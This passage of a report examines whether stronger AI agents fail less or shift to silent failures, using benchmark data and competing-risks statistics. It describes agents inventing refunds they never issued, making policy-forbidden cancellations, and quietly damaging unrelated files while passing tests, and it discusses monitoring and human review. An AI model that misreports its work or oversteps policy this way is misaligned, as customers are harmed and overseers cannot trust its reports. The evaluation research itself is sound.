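# Do stronger language models remove agent failures or move them elsewhere?

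## What counts as an agent failure, and the two answers to the question

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to complete a task. The model only produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, carries out the model's tool calls, returns the results, and stops the agent after a set number of steps. Companies use agents to write code, do research, operate computers and deal with customers. When a stronger model comes out, a company can put it into its existing harness, and the agent usually completes more of its tasks but still fails at some. There may just be fewer failures than before, or some of them may have moved to places where nobody checks for them.

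*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Failures also depend on both, because whether a mistake does any damage, and whether anyone sees it, depends partly on the software that receives the model's output.

### One task and four ways to fail it

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, and many later studies use it. Half of the test is set at an imaginary airline, where the agent can look up reservations, search for flights, and book, change or cancel trips. It has to follow a written policy.

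Suppose a customer wants to cancel two unflown bookings because of a change of plans. One is a business-class trip. The other is an economy trip bought last week without travel insurance. The airline's policy lets anyone cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business passengers can cancel, while economy passengers need insurance and a reason it covers. So the agent should cancel the business trip and refuse to cancel the economy one. Before cancelling anything, it has to identify the customer, look up both reservations, list what it is about to do and wait for the customer to agree.

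A run is one agent's attempt at one task (Anthropic calls this a "trial"). A failure mode is a named way a run can go wrong. Here are four failure modes for this task.

The agent may write a malformed call, such as a cancellation request with no reservation number, and the tool returns an error. One bad call doesn't necessarily make the run fail, because the agent can read the error and try again. But if it never gets the call right, the business trip stays booked.

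The agent may also get stuck in a loop, looking up the same reservation over and over until the harness stops it. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, lists both malformed calls and loops as signs of fragile execution. Its benchmark limits every run to 20 rounds to contain loops, while τ-bench allows 30 actions, counting both tool calls and messages to the customer.

In the forbidden cancellation, the agent cancels both trips and the tool accepts both calls. The τ-bench policy explicitly warns about this: "The API does not check these for the agent". *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) calls this kind of tool "policy-permissive". It may check that the reservation exists, but it does not check the fare class or the insurance. Other tools enforce their own rules. For example, τ-bench's retail exchange tool returns an error if the order has not yet arrived. The same lapse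 by the same model can therefore produce an error message with one tool and a wrongly cancelled flight with another. A developer can also put the missing check into the harness. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) does this with a gate that refuses rule-breaking actions before they take effect.

Finally, the agent may report a refund that never happened. It tells the customer that the business trip is cancelled and the money is on its way, but the database contains no cancellation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that announces a $686 refund that the system has no record of.

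The malformed call and the loop are loud failures, which leave an obvious signal such as an error or a stall. An agent that gives up on a feasible task and passes the customer to a human has also failed loudly, because its admission is a signal. The forbidden cancellation and the invented refund are silent failures, which leave no such signal. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) uses these terms for failures in the servers that connect applications to models, but they apply fairly well to agents too. The paper's reason for the distinction also applies: engineers repair loud failures because an alarm goes off, while silent ones persist "because nothing flags them".

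In this report, "silent" describes how a failure appears to whoever operates the agent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) uses similar words for tool faults as they appear to the agent. A search tool, for example, may return an error, or it may return wrong data that looks fine. The two kinds of failure are connected, since an agent that trusts wrong data will often fail silently itself.

A false success is a silent failure in which the agent reports that it completed the task. Advani mainly has in mind the invented refund, where the agent's claim contradicts the database. The forbidden cancellation also fits the term, and it may be harder to discover. A customer waiting for a refund will eventually complain, but one whose economy ticket the agent wrongly cancelled got what they asked for and has no reason to.

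### How a benchmark decides that a run failed

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. In τ-bench a second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. The people who wrote the tasks worked each script over until only one final state of the database was correct under the policy, and they recorded the actions that lead to it. After the run, a program compares the actual database with the correct one. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as an amount of money. Yao and colleagues write the score as

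r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the database matches and 0 if it does not, and r_output is 1 or 0 for the required facts. A miss on either makes the whole run a failure.

In the example, the correct database has the business trip cancelled and the economy trip intact. If the agent never recovers from its malformed call or its loop, or only claims to have cancelled the business trip, that trip stays active. If it makes the forbidden cancellation, the economy trip is gone. All four runs score zero, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. Roig complains more generally that a reader can't tell from a score of 75% how the agent fails in the other 25% of cases.

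The method also does not check anything that leaves no trace in the database. An agent that correctly cancels the business trip but never asks for the confirmation that the policy requires still passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a good run. The practice has continued in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline task from τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench. A language model judges whether the agent complied with the policy, but the benchmark records the verdict and gives it a weight of zero.

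Other kinds of task need other graders. For code, benchmarks usually run tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public Python projects, accepts a repair only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, as with a research summary, benchmark designers use either a model that judges against written criteria or people. Anthropic's guide describes model judges as flexible but inconsistent from one reading to the next, and advises calibrating them against human experts, who are slow and expensive.

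Graders also make mistakes, so a count of failures can miss real ones and include false ones. Suppose the customer had no business trip and wanted only to cancel the economy one. The correct final database would then be the same as the starting one, and an agent that did nothing could pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) identified this defect in a τ-bench task about a flight cancellation and refund. Graders can also fail good work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the reference answer did. Some benchmark users discard faulty tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

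### What a deployed system has instead

A real airline doesn't know in advance what its database should look like after each customer's request, so it relies on detectors to find failures. A detector is anything that flags failed runs without using a known correct outcome, such as a rule, a test, a model acting as judge, or a human reviewer.

For the cancellation task, an alert on tool errors and on runs that hit the step limit would catch the malformed call and the loop, and most systems already produce those signals. The silent failures take more work to catch. Catching the forbidden cancellation requires programming the cancellation policy a second time, outside the model, and catching the invented refund requires comparing the agent's closing message with the database. Both checks are feasible, but only for failures someone has anticipated. Coding agents get better feedback. *Locating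 Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) explains that a failing test or an error trace can expose a coding mistake that the agent's own reasoning missed, whereas an agent that clicks through ordinary software gets much poorer feedback.

Monitoring an agent can also cost about as much as running it, according to *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. A badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm its operators with false alarms or miss the failures that matter. Automated monitoring can also miss a great deal. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of incidents in one deployed agent system that had thousands of tests, and concludes that "the best detector was a human reading the product". The finding comes from a single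 system, but it casts doubt on plans to replace the human first.

### The two answers

One answer to the question is that stronger models fail less, so the problem shrinks. This assumes that agents fail because they lack ability. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) takes this view, saying that agents fail when "model capabilities fall short of task demands". It sorts failure modes by the ability that was lacking, such as tool use, planning or following instructions. The paper proposes adapting the harness so that a cheaper model will do, but if this diagnosis is right, a stronger model should close the same gap.

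Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, state the conclusion as an objection to their own work: "sufficiently capable models will also be reliable". They accept this in the limit, since a model that always succeeds is trivially consistent. But they reply that current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks, and that before models reach it, two with the same accuracy can be very different to use. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that a team can identify and exclude, while the other fails on different tasks every time.

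The reply is fair, but the first answer does not really depend on models being perfect. A model that reads the cancellation policy more carefully should break it less often, which would be an improvement at any level of accuracy.

The other answer is that failures move. An agent that cannot write a valid cancellation call will never make a forbidden cancellation. With a model that can write the call, the agent also has to decide whether the cancellation is allowed, and it can get that wrong. There is also some doubt that failure means missing ability. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes agent failure as "partially a reliability problem, not merely a capability problem", because chance variation in a model's output can push an agent off a path that it is able to follow.

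This second answer has a weak and a strong form, which people tend to conflate. The weak form is only that the mix of failures changes. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), comparing stronger and weaker models, describes "a shift in failure *character*, not merely magnitude". The mix can change even while every kind of failure becomes rarer. If loud failures fall from eight in a hundred runs to one, and silent ones from two to one, silent failures rise from a fifth of the total to half, even though there are fewer of them.

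The strong form of this answer is that stronger models increase the share of all runs that fail without anyone noticing. *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (Gorman, 2026) comes close to this view. Gorman, who trains software developers, has looked into claims that coding agents work unattended for hours or days, and thinks the usual explanation is a high probability that "the code's broken and they don't realise it". This is a blogger's opinion, and it doesn't include the comparison between a weaker and a stronger model that the strong form needs, but it does show how agents can seem reliable because their failures go unnoticed.

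### Why it matters after an upgrade

Suppose that, in the airline example, a staff member reviews every cancellation before it takes effect, and the airline then switches to a stronger model. Error alerts drop, and the agent hands fewer cases to staff. These changes don't by themselves show that the reviewer has become unnecessary.

Both answers predict fewer alerts, so the airline can't use the alert count to choose between them. If the first is right, the reviewer now spends the day approving correct cancellations, and the airline gets very little for its money. If only the weak form of the second is right, the airline may well need less review, but it should focus the remaining review on policy violations and unsupported claims, whereas the old routine was perhaps mostly cleaning up after errors. If the strong form is right, the reviewer has been catching failures that the alerts miss,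 and those failures are now more common.

Removing the reviewer also means the airline needs a more reliable agent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because a person who approves each action can catch failures. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. Partnership on AI says the amount of monitoring should depend on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether they can be reversed, and how much freedom the agent has; it lists financial transactions as irreversible and scheduling as low-stakes. A fall in alerts that would justify leaving a meeting scheduler unsupervised may therefore be far too small to justify doing the same with an agent that pays out refunds.

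## How common a failure mode is, and how large its share of failures is

The weak form of the claim that failures move elsewhere is about the share of failed runs that failed in a particular way, while the strong form is about the share of all runs that failed without anyone noticing. Published breakdowns of agent failures mostly give shares of failed runs, which are easy to misread as shares of all runs.

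### Rates and shares

Say an agent makes N runs and someone gives each failed run exactly one label. The total failure rate F is the number of failed runs divided by N. The rate of failure mode i, written f_i, is the number of runs that fail in that way divided by N. Its share of failures is

s_i = f_i / F.

The rates add up to F, but the shares always add up to 1, so one share can't fall unless another rises. If an upgrade removes mode j completely and changes nothing else, every other share is multiplied by 1/(1 − s_j). Suppose the airline agent fails in 50 of 100 runs, 40 by looping and 10 by making a forbidden cancellation. If a new model never loops and completes those 40 tasks correctly, forbidden cancellations rise from 20% of failures to 100%, even though their number stays at 10.

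Multiplying a share by F gives the rate back. It follows that a mode has become more common only if its share rose by a larger factor than the total failure rate fell:

s_new / s_old > F_old / F_new.

If the failure rate halves, a share has to more than double before that kind of failure is any more frequent than it was. (Some studies give a run several labels. The shares can then add up to more than 1, but multiplying one by F still gives its rate.)

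### A spreadsheet study, recalculated

*SheetMind* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports enough numbers to do this for an agent that edits spreadsheets. A "Manager" splits the instruction into subtasks, a second component chooses each edit, and a third checks whether the edit had the intended effect. The researchers ran the agent on 221 tasks with three OpenAI models of increasing strength, and a program compared each finished workbook with a reference. They conclude that the stronger the model, "the more of what remains is a silent content error rather ...".

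| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks, of 221 | 128 | 92 | 86 |
| Never finished, share of failures | 59% | 42% | 30% |
| Never finished, tasks | about 76 | 39 | about 26 |
| Wrong values, share of failures | 24% | 28% | 34% |
| Wrong values, tasks | about 31 | 26 | about 29 |
| All other failures, tasks | about 21 | 27 | about 31 |

The counts for GPT-5-mini come from the paper. Those marked "about" are derived from rounded percentages and could be off by one or so.

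The conclusion is correct about shares, since wrong values grow from about a quarter of failures to a third. But the percentage of all tasks with wrong values hardly changes, at 14% for GPT-3.5, 12% for GPT-5-mini and 13% for GPT-5. Their share grew because stalls fell from about 34% of tasks to 12%, which reduced total failures. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, the failure rate fell by a factor of 1.49 and the share of wrong values rose by a factor of 1.42, so wrong values became very slightly rarer.

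The last row complicates the case for the first answer. The remaining failures, mostly wrong charts, number formats and pivot tables, went up. Adding them to the wrong values gives about 52, 53 and 60 tasks that the agent finished but still failed. An increase of seven or eight tasks could easily be chance.

The increase in silent failures may also be larger than this. Chen and colleagues mention that another model, Llama-3.1-70B, reported completion on only 16% of tasks, "like GPT-3.5". If GPT-3.5's rate was also 16%, it reported completing about 35 tasks, so it falsely reported success on at most that many. GPT-5-mini reported completion on 52 workbooks that were wrong. Depending on how one classifies GPT-3.5's failures, silent failures either stayed roughly level or rose by about half, and one can't tell which from the rising share of wrong values.

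### What can happen to a failure mode

A failure mode can have five outcomes when a stronger model replaces a weaker one. Removal means that a task that failed in this way under the weaker model passes under the stronger one. Persistence means that the task fails in the same way under both, and conversion means that it fails under both but in a different way. A new appearance is a mistake that the stronger model makes at a point the weaker model reached and handled correctly, most clearly in a task that the weaker model passed. Unmasking means that a failure mode becomes more frequent because runs no longer fail at an earlier stage.

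On any single task, unmasking looks like a conversion. For example, the weaker model loops while looking up a reservation, and the stronger one finds it and makes a forbidden cancellation. But a conversion can also happen without unmasking. Both models may reach the cancellation decision, where one cancels a ticket it shouldn't and the other refuses to cancel one it should. Telling these cases apart requires a record of how far each run got.

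To tell the outcomes apart, one needs each task's result under both models. Separate totals won't do. Here are two imaginary upgrades of the airline agent, each tested on the same 100 tasks:

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Upgrade A | Upgrade B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 60 | 45 | No failure |
| Pass | Forbidden cancellation | 0 | 15 | New appearance |
| Malformed call | Pass | 20 | 25 | Removal |
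| Malformed call | Malformed call | 5 | 5 | Persistence |
| Malformed call | Forbidden cancellation | 5 | 0 | Conversion, by unmasking |
| Forbidden cancellation | Pass | 0 | 10 | Removal |
| Forbidden cancellation | Forbidden cancellation | 10 | 0 | Persistence |

The totals are identical. In both upgrades, passes rise from 60 to 80, malformed calls fall from 30 to 5, and forbidden cancellations rise from 10 to 15. But in upgrade A the stronger model does at least as well on every task, and the five extra forbidden cancellations were waiting behind malformed calls. In upgrade B it has fixed all ten of the old forbidden cancellations and made fifteen new ones on tasks that used to work. An airline might accept A and would probably want to investigate B before letting it near customers. (With only one run per task, some of these changes would be chance.)

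*SheetMind* doesn't publish a full table of this kind, but it gives enough data to fill in part of one. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 both failed the same 83 tasks. GPT-5 passed nine tasks that GPT-5-mini failed, and failed three that GPT-5-mini passed. GPT-5-mini left 39 tasks unfinished. GPT-5 can have passed at most nine of those, so it failed at least 30. But GPT-5 left only about 26 tasks unfinished in total, so it must have failed at least four of the 30 in some other way.

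New failures seem to have been rare. All three models failed on 81 of the tasks, so at most five of GPT-5's 86 failures were on tasks that GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had passed. When both models failed a task, they did not always fail in the same way.

A comparison of harnesses in the same paper, with the model unchanged, shows how much a net figure can leave out. With GPT-5-mini, adding the Manager to the basic agent cut silently wrong workbooks from 73 to 55. This net drop of 18 came from removing 31 silent failures and adding 13. Most of the 31 became failures that the system could detect, and the number of tasks passed rose by only three.

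Both measures depend on how finely the labels divide failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a method for finding agent failures in generated test environments, groups failures by what specifically went wrong. Of 961 failures, 264 fell into a conventional category called "incomplete", and the finer method split these 264 across 163 groups. Two runs that a coarse scheme counts as the same failure may therefore have little in common, and a failure that seems to persist in a stronger model may have been converted into a different one. Even with finer labels, the paper finds specific errors that persist between model versions and when the same model runs in a different harness.

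### How unmasking works

Imagine that the cancellation task has three stages: the agent has to write valid calls, then find the right reservation, then apply the fare rules. It can only fail at a stage that it reaches. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of passing each stage once there, the rate of third-stage failures over all runs is

f₃ = p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃).

Suppose the weaker model passes the three stages with probabilities 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and the stronger model passes them with probabilities 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80. The stronger model is then much better at the first two stages and equally good at the third, the fare rules.

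| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at stage 1, of all runs | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| Fails at stage 2, of all runs | 18.0% | 4.9% |
| Reaches stage 3 | 42.0% | 93.1% |
| Fails at stage 3, of all runs | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Succeeds | 33.6% | 74.5% |
| Stage 3, share of failures | 13% | 73% |

Fare-rule failures more than double, from 8.4% to 18.6% of runs, although the skill behind them hasn't changed. This is an increase in the rate, unlike the rise in the share of wrong values in *SheetMind*. The airline would have more wrongly cancelled tickets but far fewer failures overall, 25.5% of runs, down from 66.4%, so supporters of both answers could cite this upgrade as evidence.

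To keep fare-rule failures at 8.4% of runs, the stronger model would have to fail at only 9% of the cases that reach the third stage, less than half the weaker model's 20%. If a model improves by more than that, the failure mode becomes rarer even though more runs reach the stage where it occurs. Over a long series of models, some late-stage failures will probably become more common at first and then less common, once the early stages have little left to improve.

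In this example, one can also divide the fare-rule failures by the number of runs that reached that stage, instead of by all failures or all runs. Only this rate shows whether the model got better at the fare rules. The rate over all runs matters more to the airline when it decides how much to spend on review.

### When only the mix has changed

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* gives the clearest statement of the unmasking idea in the literature, but without numbers. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models on 150 customer-support tasks at a fictional computer-parts retailer and sorted the failures into five levels: tool use, planning, adapting when something fails, staying grounded in the facts, and common sense. Strong models failed mostly at the last two levels, while weak models failed mostly at the first two and rarely got far enough for common sense to be the main obstacle,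 "because they failed earlier in the hierarchy".

Their examples are convincing. Nova 1 Pro, a weaker model from Amazon, was asked to find gold and platinum customers with urgent support tickets, and it searched for tickets belonging to a customer whose ID was "gold". GPT-5 made no such mistakes on another task, but when a customer who wanted a new graphics card mentioned that the name on her account should be Sarah Kim, it took this as a request to change the name.

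Ritchie and colleagues don't report how often failures occur at each of the five levels or what share of all failures each level accounts for, and they leave that counting to future work. They do report that Nova 1 Pro passed 4% of tasks and that GPT-5.2, the best model, passed 61%. GPT-5.2's common-sense failures therefore can't exceed 39% of tasks, but the pass rates don't show whether they are more frequent than Nova 1 Pro's. The levels also aren't strictly successive. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented an email address, which is a failure of grounding, and then recovered by searching in another way, which is a lower-level skill. Ritchie and colleagues say that the abilities overlap and can develop in parallel, so the three-stage arithmetic applies less neatly to them than to steps that have to happen in order.

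*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports numbers for six models run on 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and finance. Its main claim is that stronger models leave out tool calls they should make, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event, while weaker ones choose the wrong tools or keep repeating calls.

The published failure breakdown consists of shares. The paper also gives overall scores, so approximate rates are easy to recover. These are for one of its three harnesses, LlamaIndex, with the models ordered from highest to lowest score:

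| Model | Failed scenarios | Omitted call, share of failures | Omitted call, of all scenarios | Wrong or repeated call, of all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 12% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 52% | 14% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 29% | 57% | 17% | 10% |
| Qwen3-Max | 33% | 40% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34% | 55% | 19% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 39% | 14% | 19% |

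The three strongest models omit calls in 12% to 17% of scenarios, and the three weakest in 13% to 19%, so omissions don't appear to become more common as models improve. Stronger models choose wrong tools and repeat calls less often, which makes omissions a larger share of their remaining failures. These rates are rough, because an agent can also fail a scenario by giving a wrong answer after a correct series of calls. Counting only failures in the calls lowers all the figures but doesn't change the pattern.

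GPT-OSS-120B also doesn't fit the division into strong and weak. It has the second-lowest score, but its failures look like those of GPT-5.2 Pro, and Naik and colleagues group it with the frontier models when they discuss omissions. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.2 Pro both come from OpenAI, so the similarity may have more to do with how a company trains its models than with how strong they are. *CritICL* (2026), a study of how the errors of small language models can help larger ones, gives some support for this. It finds that the ranking of failure modes is fairly stable between weaker and stronger models of one family, but much less similar across families. The study deals with errors in reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. Still, it is a reason to be suspicious of comparisons between weak and strong models when the models come from different companies.

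Sometimes the mix of failures barely changes. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small and frontier models on terminal tasks. Repeating steps, disobeying the specification and checking the work poorly are among the most frequent failures for every model. The figures are again shares of failed runs. All three problems appear in a larger share of the small models' failures than of those of the frontier model GLM-5.2, and the small models also fail more often overall. Both factors in f = F × s are therefore larger for the small models, so all three problems are rarer across all runs for the frontier model. A fourth problem, not realising when to stop, has a similar share for both, so it too is less frequent in the stronger model. This is about the strongest evidence for the first answer that shares alone can provide, though a language model assigned the labels and may have made errors.

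### Unmasking in measured rates

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does report an increase in a rate that fits the unmasking story. Its benchmark has 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, with files such as spreadsheets, calendars and emails. After each run, one set of checks tests whether the agent did the task, and a separate check tests whether every file unrelated to the task is unchanged. For example, an agent might mark a case as expired in last year's register before finding the current register and marking it there too. The task checks would pass, but last year's register would now be wrong.

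The paper's breakdown of failures by type gives only shares, but its main results are rates over all tasks. Subtracting the runs that passed both kinds of check from those that passed the task's own tests gives the rate of runs that seem successful and have damaged something else. The last column is that rate divided by the pass rate. Six of the nine models, from weakest to strongest:

| Model | Passes the task's tests | Damages another file | Passes and damages another file | Damage among passing runs |
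|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 21.5% | 49.8% | 10.7% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 50.4% | 12.7% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.9% | 41.3% | 16.8% | 41% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.3% | 34.0% | 15.7% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 26.1% | 13.1% | 25% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 59.3% | 17.5% | 10.1% | 17% |

The share of runs that pass the tests but quietly damage a file (fourth column) rises and then falls, as the three-stage arithmetic would suggest. Upgrading from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B would raise it from 12.7% to 16.8%, although the larger model is more careful. Moving on to Gemini-3.1-Pro would lower it to 10.1%, below where it started. The table therefore includes upgrades that support each answer.

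In Ranaldi and colleagues' results, the weakest models damage unrelated files in about half of all runs, far more often than the strong ones. This doesn't really support their explanation for the low figure for weak models, which is that few of those models' runs survive long enough to change anything. Most of the weak models' damage happens in runs that also fail the task's tests, so the tests already flag those runs. Between EuroLLM-9B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, the total amount of damage falls by nearly two thirds, but the share of damaging runs that pass the tests rises from about a fifth to 58%.

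In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight AI agents control simulated robots, and divided 427 tasks into steps such as opening a fridge, putting a tomato inside and closing the fridge. For each failed attempt, another AI agent labelled the step where it went wrong and what happened there. They warn that shares of failures "should not be read as failure rates", and also calculate how often an agent fails at a step once it has reached it.

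Dropping objects is an example of a failure mode whose share of failures can be misleading on its own. In the test settings closest to a real robot's working conditions, a lost hold accounts for 17.4% of the failures of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent. That is a larger share than for any other agent, and compares with 12.5% for Kimi 3.1 Pro, a weaker model. But GPT-6 Astra failed 316 times in these settings and Kimi 432 times, so the number of lost holds was about the same, at roughly 55 for GPT-6 Astra and 54 for Kimi, on largely the same tests. GPT-6 Astra also lost its hold less often per opportunity, in 5.6% of the steps it reached that required a grasp, compared with 8.1% for Kimi.

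That last difference is uncertain. The other seven agents have a pooled rate of 7.5% per grasp step, and the 95% interval for the gap between them and GPT-6 Astra runs from −0.2 to 3.6 percentage points, which just includes zero. The stronger models are much more clearly better at avoiding a different failure, in which the robot never makes the contact it needs, such as when it misses the object altogether. The three strongest agents fail this way at 2.7% to 3.7% of the contact steps they reach, and the five weaker ones at 9.1% to 18.5%.

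Stronger agents also tend to fail later in the task. In the main test setting, 62% of the weaker agents' located failures are at the first step, compared with 41% for the strongest three agents. Of the attempts in that setting that got past the step where other agents most often failed, only a third completed the task, and most of the rest failed at a later step.

### What removing a cause would do

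Unmasking matters for planning as well as for interpretation. A team that knows its agent fails mostly at the first stage will want to know what would happen if a better model fixed that stage. The team can't work this out from the existing failures.

In the three-stage example, 42 of the weaker model's 100 runs reached the fare rules, and 8.4 failed there. The other 58 stopped earlier, so we don't know how the model would have applied the fare rules in them. If they are like the 42, a fifth of them would fail, and fixing the first two stages would bring third-stage failures to 20 in 100. If the tasks that cause trouble early also have complicated fares, half of the 58 might fail, which would bring the total to about 37. The observed results are equally consistent with any total from 8.4, if all 58 would pass, to 66.4, if all would fail, so narrowing that range requires an assumption about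 the 58.

Statisticians met the same difficulty in studies of mortality, where they call it competing risks. No one can observe when an animal that died of one disease would have died of another. *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved how serious this is. Each animal is treated as having a potential survival time for each cause of death, meaning the age at which that cause would kill it if no other cause existed. An observer sees only the shortest of these times and the cause it belongs to. To estimate what would happen without one of the causes, statisticians usually assumed that the potential times were independent of each other.

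Tsiatis showed that a model with independent causes can exactly reproduce any set of observed deaths by age and cause. Infinitely many models with dependent causes can reproduce the same deaths, but they can give different predictions of what would happen if one cause disappeared. So neither a good fit nor any amount of data of the same kind can show that the causes are independent.

His example has two causes. The probability that the first potential time exceeds t₁ and the second exceeds t₂ is

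exp(−λt₁ − μt₂ − δt₁t₂),

where δ links the two causes. If only the first cause existed, the chance of surviving to age t would be exp(−λt), whatever the value of δ. An analyst who assumes independence would instead calculate exp(−λt − δt²/2) from the observed deaths. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, which are among the values Tsiatis uses, the true chance of surviving to age 10 is 37%. The calculation gives 14%, without any error in the data or the arithmetic.

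Agent failures pose the same problem of unseen outcomes, and the same solutions apply, although a failed run has no age at death in quite this sense. One solution is to measure variables that affect the risks, which for an agent might be the length of a task or the number of tools it needs. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) sets out conditions, for two standard families of survival models, under which such variables make it possible to recover information that the causes of death alone don't provide. This still relies on the chosen model being right.

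A better way is usually to remove the suspected cause and run the agent again, which a team testing an agent can often do. In *WORLDBENCH*, hitting the limit of 30 steps was the largest failure category for the smallest models. For EuroLLM-9B, it accounted for 43% of failures, or about 38 tasks in every 100. When Ranaldi and colleagues raised the limit to 50 steps, the proportion of tasks completed without damage rose only from 10.8% to 11.9%, so the limit was rarely the reason those runs failed. The agents mostly spent the extra steps rereading the same files and making edits that didn't help.

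Removing two causes together can also help more than the sum of their separate effects. Wang and colleagues reran 91 failures of GPT-6 Astra at steps needing precision, such as fitting parts together, under different conditions. With the success signal hidden and no extra help, which is close to just trying again, 19% succeeded. Giving the agent the exact position of every object raised this only to 21%, and unlimited resets raised it to 36%. With both, it was 47%, compared with about 38% if the two effects simply added up. The extra nine points are uncertain with so few failures, but they suggest that exact positions help more when the agent can also retry. A team that tested the position data alone would probably have concluded that it wasn't worth providing.

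## What a series of stronger models can show

In *WORLDBENCH*, quiet file damage becomes more common and then rarer again as models get stronger. Comparing two models can't reveal a pattern like this. Detecting it requires a capability ladder, a series of models from weaker to stronger that run the same tasks under the same conditions. If the conditions are the same, any change in the failures comes from the models or from chance. Usually some condition changes too, and its effects are easy to mistake for effects of the models.

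*EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses the term "capability ladder" differently, for a series of stages within one task. Its agents try to exploit known bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and a program records how far each agent gets, from running the faulty code, through crashing the engine, to running code of the attacker's choice. This grading shows where a run stopped, which is necessary for spotting unmasking. But the stages are part of the task and can be used to grade a single model, whereas a ladder in the sense used here requires several models.

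### Four kinds of ladder

| Kind of ladder | What it can hold fixed | What may change along with strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes within one family | Developer, generation, harness | Training recipe for each size, memory needs |
| Successive releases | Developer, harness | Training recipe, exposure to the benchmark, serving |
| Levels of reasoning effort | The model itself, harness | Time and computation per step, so the chance of hitting a limit |
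| Mixed leaderboard | Tasks and grader | Developer, training, harness, limits, serving |

Models of different sizes from one family seem to make the cleanest series, though a developer may train its small models differently from its large ones. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tests models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but doesn't treat one of them as a step on the scale because it comes from another family. Size is also a poor measure of strength. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) found that one model with about 2 billion parameters passed 22 of 24 tasks under each of three prompts, roughly as many as a 120-billion-parameter model. Another model with about 2 billion parameters passed none with the shortest prompt.

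Successive releases are closer to what a company faces when it upgrades. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked five Qwen models from Alibaba and five DeepSeek models by a published coding index and ran them all with reasoning mode off. The comparison is careful, but newer models have also had different training, and Hu and colleagues suspect that some of it targeted the popular bug-fixing benchmarks. The harness can change between releases too. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so comparing scores from before and after that date would compare harnesses as well as models.

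Many models also let the user choose how much they reason before acting. Comparing effort levels within one model rules out differences in training as an explanation for the results. The same comparison doesn't work across models, because their effort levels aren't equivalent. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) requested "max" effort from two of its twelve agents and "high" from the rest, and warns that these settings don't equalise computation across providers. More reasoning also takes longer, so a higher setting could produce more timeouts under a time limit. Comparing effort levels also provides little evidence about what a newly trained model would do.

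Mixed leaderboards are the easiest to find but the hardest to interpret. In *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra runs in OpenAI's Codex harness, Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the other five models in OpenCode. Claude has scores for only 10 of the 20 tasks because its provider's safety filter stopped the rest, so its average covers a different set of tasks from the other models' averages.

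Running models in a shared harness can even reverse a published ranking. On the retail half of τ-bench, the original scores were 61.2% for GPT-4o and 20.0% for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both models in one general-purpose harness, where GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 55.7%. GPT-4o stayed ahead on the airline half. Anyone using the retail tasks to study what changes as models get stronger would first have to decide which of these two is stronger.

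### Time limits and serving

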